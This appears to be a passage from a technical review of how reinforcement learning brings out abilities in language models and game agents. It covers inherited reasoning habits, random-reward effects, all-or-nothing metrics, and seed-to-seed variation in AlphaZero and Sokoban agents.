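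The researchers also examined a related model's internal activity during training, breaking it down into recognisable features, such as one that responds to the start of a new reasoning step. Training mainly strengthened features related to layout, and about 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 updates. When the researchers added these features to the untrained model, the share of answers in the required format rose from 9.2% to 60%. Its score when only correct answers in that format counted rose from 5% to 19.2%, about what reinforcement learning had achieved.

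Much of the early gain therefore came from changes in how the model presented answers it could already work out. But when Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 updates after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient grading that ignored format. Better formatting can't explain that rise, which suggests that longer training also added some reasoning ability, though more slowly than it had changed the format.

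### The "aha moment"

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning produces new reasoning comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published in 2025. The developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without the usual imitation stage because they suspected that human examples would keep it from finding better methods. Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. The developers saw a sudden rise in its use of the word "wait" as a distinct change in how it reasoned, and as evidence that it could develop strategies nobody had taught it.

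*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 competition problems. The base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but its reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also found self-reflection in a much smaller pretrained model, though far less often than in a version trained on a reasoning model's solutions.

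These checks establish that the habit came before reinforcement learning, but not where it came from. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced it through OLMo-3, a model whose developers released copies from every stage of training. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included written-out reasoning, the rate was 4.03. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 12.7.

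The researchers also looked at 18 training runs that started from models which hardly ever used "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word remained practically absent in 17 of the runs, and similar expressions such as "hold on" did not replace it. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8%, a score held down by the prompt format, to 91.4%, and used "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. In the one exception, the word's frequency rose from once in about 434,000 tokens before training to about 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens afterwards.

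Reinforcement learning probably did not create the self-checking in the "aha moment", but it did make it much more common. A model can also improve without this habit. However, Kou and colleagues measured it by counting words, so they may have missed cases where a model checked its work without using those words.

### Habits that help a model improve

Some inherited habits may matter more than particular words. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) concentrates on four:

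- verification, or checking intermediate results;
- backtracking, or dropping an approach after finding an error;
- setting subgoals, or breaking a problem into smaller steps;
- backward chaining, or working back from the desired result.

The researchers tested this on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning improved a Qwen model, which already showed these behaviours, far more than a Llama model of similar size, which mostly lacked them. When the researchers first gave the Llama model worked examples that displayed the behaviours, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as the Qwen model, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

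That last result is the most informative because examples with wrong answers can't have taught the model correct solutions. The preparation must have worked by changing how the model searched. A model that checks and backtracks gets several chances within one rollout, so it earns its first rewards sooner. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied the same kind of training to a range of base models, similarly concludes that training fails if the problems are too hard for the base model to explore.

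### Rewards that carry no information

Training can improve a model even when the rewards have nothing to do with its answers, which suggests that some of the ability was inherited from pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

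Random rewards could improve a model by chance. If four answers receive random rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, GRPO gives them advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The opposite rewards are equally likely and would produce the opposite update, so the average update is zero. But each update still moves the model in a direction that depends on its answers. Training becomes a random walk through variations on what the model already does. If the model already has a useful habit, some training runs will happen to strengthen it.

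Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, work out why the effects need not cancel. For a smooth measure of behaviour $f$, such as the probability of using a certain method, the average change after one small update is roughly

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\, C(\theta)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $C(\theta)$ describes how widely the random updates spread in each direction, and $\nabla^2 f(\theta)$ describes how $f$ curves as the parameters change. (The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product.) If $f$ curves upward, a step one way adds more than the opposite step takes away. The result can also be negative, so random rewards may do harm.

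One proposed cause is clipping, the limit that GRPO and PPO place on how far an update can usefully change a token's probability. Clipping may favour behaviour that is already common, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in Python code. But in Mao and colleagues' main experiment, only 519 of 318,000 updates contained any token outside the limits, so clipping can hardly explain the gains there. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead points to the strength of the model, because random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes when most of the model's answers are right.

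Data contamination is a simpler possibility. If the benchmark was in the pretraining text, reinforcement learning may only help the model recall answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that none of its training problems come from the sources listed for the Qwen model. But memorised test problems could still produce the same misleading gains.

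Contamination probably explains much of the original result, since the gains also mostly vanished on the 2025 AIME. But it can't explain every case, because Mao and colleagues found large gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves.

### When a model becomes trainable

Mao and colleagues used random rewards to find out when, during pretraining, a model acquires abilities that later training can draw out. They took 37 checkpoints, or copies of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, each saved after training on a different amount of text. They gave each checkpoint 500 updates of reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems, in four runs with rewards for correct answers and eight with random rewards, and then tested it on 200 new problems. The table shows the lowest and highest final accuracy at some of these checkpoints.

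| Text seen (tokens) | Accuracy before | After correct rewards | After random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| 462 billion | 3.5% | 3.5–8.5% | 0–4.5% |
| 839 billion | 3.5% | 16.5–55% | 1.5–4% |
| 3,896 billion (end of pretraining) | 2.5% | 61.5–90.5% | 2–13% |
| 5 billion more (mid-training) | 13.5% | 98.5–100% | 2.5–77.5% |
| 21 billion more | 26% | 98–100% | 3–89.5% |
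| 50 billion more | 20.5% | 99–100% | 0–23.5% |

Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. Correct rewards began to work later in pretraining, and random rewards sometimes worked in mid-training. Accuracy before reinforcement learning was a poor predictor of these gains. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5%, but correct rewards raised the first to at most 8.5% and the second to as much as 55%. The additional pretraining had improved the model's ability to learn from rewards without raising its initial score. That score counts only the model's most likely answers, so the later checkpoint may already have produced correct solutions more often among its less likely ones.

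Models became ready for reinforcement learning at very different points in training, depending on the task. One task gave the model a list of facts about invented people and cities and asked where somebody lived. By 462 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy on this task from 3% to about 97%, but they still did almost nothing for arithmetic. For short Python programs, correct rewards had little effect during ordinary pretraining, apart from one run that reached 11%. In mid-training, every run with correct rewards ended between 16.5% and 27%. Random rewards produced large gains on both tasks mainly in mid-training, and only in some runs.

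Another experiment separated the effect of answer quality from the effect of the model's state. The researchers collected answers from the last pretraining checkpoint and from one 5 billion tokens into mid-training, then trained both models on each set of answers with the same random rewards. On the earlier model's answers, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On the later model's answers, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Since the training data and rewards were the same, the later model's larger gains came from a difference in the model itself.

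It is less clear what the model learned from random rewards. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with meaningless tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in one run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The training questions evidently contributed little, and the instruction may have been enough to bring out a way of answering that the model had already learned.

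Format may account for much of the improvement. Fifteen of the arithmetic runs with random rewards ended at 50% or higher under lenient marking. Under stricter marking, which also required the answer on a separate line in the requested form, all 15 fell below 50% and 11 scored zero. Some models had also lost marks because they answered correctly and then made up another question. Ignoring everything after the first answer raised one OLMo-3 checkpoint's starting score from 15.5% to 53%. OLMo-2's mid-training data included similar word problems, so its readiness at that stage may reflect practice on this kind of task more than a general advance in reasoning.

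### How far inheritance explains timing

Agents that start from random parameters, such as those in hide-and-seek, have no pretrained capabilities. Yue and colleagues contrast language models with programs that learned Go and Atari games on their own. The closest equivalent for such agents is a skill learned earlier in the same run, and the origin of that skill also needs an explanation.

Even in language models, having an ability doesn't determine how soon reinforcement learning will bring it out. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@1024 is about 64%, so by that measure it can solve the problem. But nearly every group of 16 rollouts would contain only failures, so the model might train for a long time before it learned anything from the problem.

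The training recipe can also determine whether a behavior the model already has becomes more common. Kou and colleagues found that one recipe more than doubled OLMo-3's use of "wait", while a version of GRPO that started from the same model did not increase it. Another of their runs eliminated the word from a model that had learned it by imitation.

Chance also affects the result. Mao and colleagues trained four copies of the OLMo-2 checkpoint that had 1,259 billion tokens of pretraining, using the same correct rewards and the same number of updates. Three copies ended at 57%, 66.5% and 72.5% on the arithmetic problems, while the fourth ended at 1.5%, slightly below where it had started.

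## Sudden jumps as an effect of measurement

According to the measurement explanation, learning is gradual but the measured score jumps, because an all-or-nothing score gives no credit until almost everything is right. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the same answers could score over 50% under lenient marking and zero under strict marking. The choice of score can also affect when a skill seems to appear.

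### How an all-or-nothing score produces a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability $q^{20}$ and gets $20q$ steps right on average.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
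| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

On a 20-step task, improving from 50% to 80% accuracy per step gives the agent six more correct steps on average, but it still completes the task only about 1% of the time. Nearly all the gain in completion rate comes as accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, which adds only four more correct steps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. An agent with 70% accuracy per step completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 problems.

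In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this effect could explain the sudden abilities that Wei and colleagues, among others, had reported in larger language models. If $q$, the chance of getting each token right, rises smoothly as models grow, the chance of getting all $L$ tokens of an answer right is about $q^L$, which rises steeply when $L$ is large. The average number of wrong tokens, about $L(1-q)$, still falls smoothly.

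"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps come from the choice of metric, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest model's accuracy was better than chance.

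"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Two scores accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities: exact match with the right answer, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. That percentage means less if most of the tests used these scores anyway. But for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the multiple-choice grade was replaced with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

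Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. For example, an agent that uses the right method on 80% of problems and gets every step wrong on the rest also has 80% accuracy per step, but it solves 80% of the problems, compared with 1% in the table. A high success rate can therefore come from learning a method as well as from making fewer slips.

### When the score is also the reward

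In pretraining, a language model learns from its prediction of every token, so scoring its answers differently afterward changes the graph of its progress but not what it learned. In reinforcement learning, the all-or-nothing score is often the reward itself, so the threshold for success also affects what the agent learns.

The 20-step task shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that one adjustable number $\theta$ controls the accuracy of every step, with $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If the agent earns a reward of 1 only for completing the task, exact policy gradient changes its accuracy per step at the rate

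$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 20\,q^{21}(1-q)^2$$

If the reward is the share of steps the agent gets right, the rate is $q^2(1-q)^2$. The table gives the training time in each case, in the same units as the two-action example.

| Reward | From 50% to 80% per step | From 80% to 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Only for completing all 20 steps | about 12,000 | 10 |
| For the share of correct steps | 6.5 | 18 |

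With the all-or-nothing reward, accuracy per step also plateaus and then jumps. Plotting it instead of the success rate would not make the curve smooth, because the skill itself improves suddenly. Huang and colleagues likewise find that the reward and the gradient go through the transition at the same time.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, used a continuous measure to track training with an all-or-nothing reward. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key has failed twice, the better choice is often to switch tools. They then applied a version of GRPO with a reward of 1 for escaping the room in time and 0 otherwise.

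The researchers calculated the probability of switching directly from the model, so they could detect changes too small to show up in a sample of attempts. When at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the pretraining data showed the switch, none of 90 runs learned it. Training also reduced the models' small initial probability of switching by a quarter to a half. A count of switches would have stayed near zero and hidden this decline.

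Of 210 runs with nine such rules, 138 learned none, 53 learned all nine, and only 19 fell in between. These counts also depend on a threshold, because a rule counted as learned if its switching probability rose by more than 0.05. The result is therefore better evidence that the rules improve together than that each improves suddenly.

### Jumps that remain on a continuous measure

Some jumps remain when the score is changed, even if the training signal is continuous. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a June 2026 paper from New York University, studied Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. It used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Every test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying test, for example, the model saw a string of numbers, then the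 same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing number.

A model passed the copying test once the correct token was its most likely choice. This test is all-or-nothing, so the researchers also tracked the probability of the correct token. That probability stayed very small and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, which for most of training were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied between seeds. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to copy, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average.

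The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. They copied the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest effect recovered most of the improvement. Evidently, the earlier model could already do much of the remaining computation when it attended to the right tokens.

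The probability curves alone do not prove that learning was sudden. If the probability of the right token started at one in a million and grew tenfold every 1,000 steps, it would look flat on an ordinary graph for most of the climb. The study's second set of experiments is more convincing because it tracked the loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. Small networks received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped each time a network learned which three bits determined one of the outputs. The order and timing again varied with the seed. When the researchers pushed attention toward the right bits, the plateaus disappeared.

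These networks all learned by predicting tokens, with feedback on each prediction. The study therefore shows that even a continuous training signal can produce sudden changes at unpredictable times, but it doesn't show how often this happens in reinforcement learning. The Pythia tests also covered only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Other results from supervised training support this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the same tipping point on two multiple-choice benchmarks whether the score was accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score removed a jump for LaMDA, but these results show that it doesn't always do so.

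Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks with hundreds of random seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. If exact match's all-or-nothing scoring had caused the split, it should have disappeared under the continuous measure.

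A jump on a continuous measure can still have a gradual cause. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small network to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence and measured how much of its attention went to the right numbers. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on those numbers rose noticeably. Multiplying the attention on the right numbers by ten from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. The gradual change in attention therefore helped cause the sudden fall in loss.

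### Choosing what to measure

Reward is a poor guide to progress in self-play because the opponent improves too. *PyTAG* (2024), which trained agents on tabletop games, reports win rates close to 50% in most self-play games. In tic-tac-toe, the win rate fell almost to zero as the agents got better, since skilled players usually draw. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes, so a graph of reward alone would not have shown this new defence. Baker and colleagues suspect this happened because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

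Researchers can measure agents' progress more clearly by testing them against a wider set of opponents. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) describes regular tests of 128 games against agents from eight separate runs. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) reports that the final policy for a simulated boxing game won over 80% of its games against every earlier checkpoint.

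Even a win rate against a fixed opponent can make steady progress look sudden. Under the Elo system, a player rated $d$ points above its opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

An agent that starts 800 rating points below its opponent and gains 200 points at a time would win about 1%, 3%, 9%, 24%, 50%, 76% and then 91% of its games. Its rating rises in equal steps, but most of the change in its win rate comes in the middle. Ratings are better than win rates for judging the pace of improvement, but Baker and colleagues note that ratings don't show whether an agent has learned a new strategy or become better at an old one.

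Researchers can answer that question more directly by counting behaviours, such as how often objects were moved and locked in hide-and-seek. But the results depend on what they choose to count. Total movement, for example, doesn't show whether a seeker carried a ramp toward a shelter or away from it. Counts also miss very rare behaviour. For a language model, researchers can instead calculate the probability of a particular action, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did. This makes it possible to detect a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 before the action appears in a small sample.

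Internal measures can reveal changes that don't affect behaviour, such as the late fall in complexity that Elliott and colleagues found in their cheese-seeking mouse agent. Other researchers have tested AlphaZero's network for recognisable chess concepts. But it is hard to know in advance which internal quantity matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually work out such measures from the finished model and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

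### Telling a measured jump from a real one

A simple way to test whether the metric caused a jump is to save checkpoints often and score the same outputs with partial credit. The full-pass rate in *RL Grokking Recipe*, for example, counts a program only if it passes every check, so the share of checks passed may show earlier progress. If that share rises smoothly while the full-pass rate stays flat, the all-or-nothing score probably created the jump.

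Researchers should also look at individual problems and individual runs, because averages can make learning look sudden when it isn't, or hide real jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an overall score can stay flat while performance declines on easy problems and improves on hard ones. Once the decline stops, the overall score rises as if learning had just begun. In the Pythia models, different prompts for the same task had their jumps at different steps, so an average over many prompts would rise more smoothly than the score for any one of them.

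If a jump remains after these checks, accuracy per step may still account for it. In the 20-step task, 90% accuracy per step predicts a success rate of 12%. If an agent with that accuracy succeeds 60% of the time, its mistakes must be concentrated in certain problems, perhaps because it has learned a method that works on the others. If a second agent trained with partial credit shows no plateau, the threshold in the reward was delaying learning.

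The shape of the plateau also helps distinguish the explanations. Suppose a behaviour rises from 0.1% of attempts to 10%. Halfway through the updates, it will have reached 1% if its probability grows by a constant percentage with each update, but only 0.2% under the two-action policy gradient. If the agent has not yet had its first success, or its opponents have not yet made the behaviour useful, the frequency may stay at 0.1% or even fall until shortly before the jump.

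## Whether separate runs agree on strategy and timing

Repeating a training run with a different random seed is the most direct test of how much chance affects the outcome. Separate runs should acquire the same behaviours in the same order and at similar times if the structure of the task determines what emerges and when, but they should differ if the results depend on what the agent happens to try.

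Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two sources of variation between runs. An agent starts with random network parameters, and it then collects experience that depends on further random choices. When they trained 30 agents with the same algorithm in a simple maze, the best and worst performed very differently. Language models usually lack the first source because every run starts from the same pretrained model. In *WinDOM* (2026), for example, three runs trained identical copies of a model to locate items on a computer screen. The seed affected only which 8,000 prompts the model saw, their order and the random choices in its rollouts. Agreement between such runs may be due to their shared starting point as much as to the task.

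The variation in timing between runs also helps show what causes the delay. If the delay is the wait for a single lucky success, as it is for a random agent in Deep Sea, its standard deviation is about as large as its average. If the behaviour requires $k$ equally hard discoveries in a row, the standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the average, or a third for nine discoveries. Under exact policy gradient, the length of a plateau isn't random, so two runs that start with the same probability of the right action leave the plateau at the same time.

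Close agreement in timing between runs is evidence against a long wait for one rare event. Exploration could still explain the timing, because runs that each make millions of attempts will find fairly common strategies at similar times.

### Chess knowledge in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by self-play from random parameters, without seeing human games. Its network takes a position, gives a probability for each move and predicts the result. A search procedure uses both outputs to look ahead, running 800 simulations per move. The network then learns to predict the moves the search favours and the outcome of the game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined how the network changed over a million updates.

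The researchers wanted to know when the agent acquired chess concepts that human players use. A concept here is any number that a program can calculate from a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation function, and wrote 116 more.

For every position, each of the network's 20 layers produces a list of 16,384 numbers, $z$. A linear probe tries to predict the concept's value from that list:

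$$\hat{c} = w \cdot z + b$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They then tested the probe on new positions. For concepts with a continuous value, the score is $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average. A probe this simple can't compute much about chess, so a high score suggests that the network has already computed the concept. As controls, the researchers fitted probes to the raw board and to random target values. They used the same positions for every checkpoint, so a rise in the score had to come from a change in the network.

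Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored very low at first and began to improve substantially only after 16,000 updates. By 64,000 updates, $r^2$ was above 0.75 in the later layers, and it levelled off at about 128,000 updates. Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 updates.

A network can contain information without using it, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from a few concepts. Material, the combined value of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 updates. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to matter at about 32,000.

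Familiar chess openings became common between 25,000 and 60,000 updates. Until then, the network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted 1.e4, the advance of the king's pawn, within about 10,000 updates, or 1% of training. The combined probability of four standard replies to that move rose from 20% to 80%.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, described a similar order before he had seen these measurements. He compared games between checkpoints and found that the version from 16,000 updates had only a crude sense of material. The version from 32,000 was good at material but weaker on king safety than the one from 64,000.

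McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network learns piece values before openings because opening moves make no tangible difference to its results until it can value the pieces. A good opening brings a small advantage, which is worth little to a player that then gives its pieces away. Similarly, ramp use in hide-and-seek was worth learning only once there were shelters to enter.

### What a second run repeated

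The researchers probed a second AlphaZero run with a different seed and found that concepts developed very similarly. The choice of opening moves was less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, White's third move attacks a black knight with a bishop. Black's two main replies are 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, which develops another knight, and 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn. The table gives the network's probabilities for these replies after a million updates in each of four runs.

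| Run | Berlin defence (3...Nf6) | Pawn move (3...a6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two runs settled firmly on each of the two replies, and none stayed undecided. McGrath and colleagues don't find this surprising, because chess theory sees no major difference between the moves. The network gains little by preferring either one, but training can turn a small early preference into a large one, because the search explores moves the network already favours more often and the network learns from the search's choices. This is a milder case of the lock-in described earlier, since neither choice weakens the agent's play much.

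In separate runs, the agent learned chess concepts in the same order and at roughly the same points in training, but its choice between two nearly equal moves varied. This suggests that the structure of chess and the training method determined the main stages of learning, while chance determined some of the details.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. Only two runs support the agreement on concepts, and the paper mostly describes their timing at steps that double from 16,000 to 128,000, so the runs could differ by thousands of updates and still look alike. Four runs are enough to show that both replies to the Ruy Lopez occur, but too few to estimate how often. If two runs in four choose the Berlin defence, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

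A probe may pick up something that tends to accompany a concept rather than the concept itself, and a low score may mean that the network stores the information in a form a linear probe cannot read. The researchers had to choose the concepts in advance, so two runs could differ in ways those concepts don't capture.

Agreement between seeds also doesn't show whether the game or the training recipe produced the shared results, since all the runs used the same network design and settings. McGrath and colleagues note that openings would have appeared earlier or later if the program had refreshed its self-play opponents at a different rate. The scale of training probably also helped the runs agree. By update 25,000, the network had trained on about 100 million positions from at least 3.4 million games, so no single game could have had much influence.

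The history of human chess suggests that the game alone doesn't determine how opening play develops. Early recorded players nearly always opened with 1.e4, and the range of first moves widened over the centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves and narrowed them down. Measured by entropy, the variety in human play grew from the equivalent of 1.3 equally likely moves before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's final preferences in three runs were equivalent to about seven or eight.

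### Planning in a Sokoban agent

Some emergent behaviour happens inside the network, so counting actions would miss it. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of how its actions change the board. Nobody had programmed it to plan or rewarded it for planning.

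The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board, and it updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square from those 32 numbers:

- the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did;
- the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, if it ever did.

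These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive updates, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a route that wouldn't work and then replaced it.

To test whether these apparent plans affected behaviour, the researchers changed them. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. During play, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns from random probes.

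| Layer changed | Agent's own route, trained probe | Agent's own route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These interventions are good evidence that the agent acts on its plans, whereas the AlphaZero probes could show only a correlation. The random patterns also worked in many cases, and their results varied widely, so the difference between the columns matters more than the success rate alone.

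Bush and colleagues then looked at when planning appeared. They saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the probes could decode the agent's plans and how many more levels, out of 1,000, the agent solved if it had to stand still for five steps before acting. The pause should help only an agent that plans, because it can use the time to improve its plan. The two measures rose together, and the agent benefited reliably from the pause only once its plans were well formed.

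Many abilities improve during training, so this coincidence would be weak evidence by itself. A separate test, in which a careless first push blocked a corridor, makes it more convincing. The agent solved most levels with the shortest corridors without pausing, but needed three steps of thinking time to solve most of those with the longest. This would be expected if it uses extra time to search further ahead.

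The checkpoints come from a single training run, so we can't tell from them whether another seed would start planning at the same point in training. But the paper also reports signs of planning in an agent with a different type of network and in one that played a small version of Pac-Man. Finding the same strategy in different designs is better evidence that the task influences the strategy than finding it in two seeds of one design.

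*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later examined the mechanism in more detail in a Sokoban agent with the same architecture. It found that many parts of the network directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, in the near or more distant future, and traced how the network extends paths into a plan. Because it studied the agent only after training, it adds to the evidence on what emerges but not on when.

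### When runs fall into groups

Experiments with more seeds show that whether runs agree can depend on small details of the task. The best example is the cheese-seeking mouse of Elliott and colleagues, who trained 14 or 15 networks in each of 12 settings, combining three discount factors with four frequencies of cheese in the corner. A program detected each strategy by comparing the mouse's policy in every state with an ideal version of that strategy.

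In all 12 settings, the mouse learned early to move up or left with equal probability. The timing of the later jumps varied more. In most settings, the discount factor and the position of the cheese determined whether the mouse went through the intermediate strategy of passing through the cheese on the way to the corner. But in one setting, with a discount factor of 0.98 and the cheese placed at random in 70% of episodes, the mouse used the intermediate strategy in some runs and skipped it in others. With a slightly higher discount factor, it skipped the strategy in every run. Chance seems to affect whether the mouse uses the intermediate strategy mainly when the task doesn't clearly favour using or skipping it.

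Differences between seeds can also hurt performance much more. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), some runs learned to solve several classes of equation, while others stalled. The stalled runs got at least 85% of their correct answers from the class that was easiest in training, and on new problems they often kept repeating the same few steps. With the best method for choosing training problems, six of eight runs escaped the stall, with test scores from 0.69 to 0.91. The other two had already stalled when a numerical error ended them, so it is unknown whether they would have escaped later.

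When some runs succeed and others fail, an average over all of them describes neither group. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in supervised training, so they report the share of successful runs separately from how well those runs perform.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) shows that changing what an agent can observe may remove large differences between runs. In a simulated gene-therapy task, the agent had to complete one sequence of actions before a later reward became possible. With an ordinary learning method, 16 of 50 seeds ended up completing this sequence no more than 15% of the time, while the others did better to varying degrees. When the agent's input included whether the sequence had been completed, all the seeds finished with similarly high results. The differences between the original seeds came from luck, but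 they were so large only because the agent lacked that information.

### Language models trained more than once

Repeated training runs of a language model often reach similar final scores. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained a model with GRPO three times and got average scores of 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% on six mathematics benchmarks. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), two runs of a one-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems improved from 21% and 23% to 47% and 50%. However, one run peaked at step 150 and then declined, while the other was still reaching new highs when it ended at step 200.

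Runs with similar accuracy can also differ in the range of problems they can solve. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports three GRPO runs on AIME competition problems. With one attempt per problem, they solved 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7%. With 256 attempts, they solved 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4%, so the run that solved the fewest problems with one attempt solved the most with 256. Three runs can't establish a general trade-off, but they show that a single score may not rank runs reliably.

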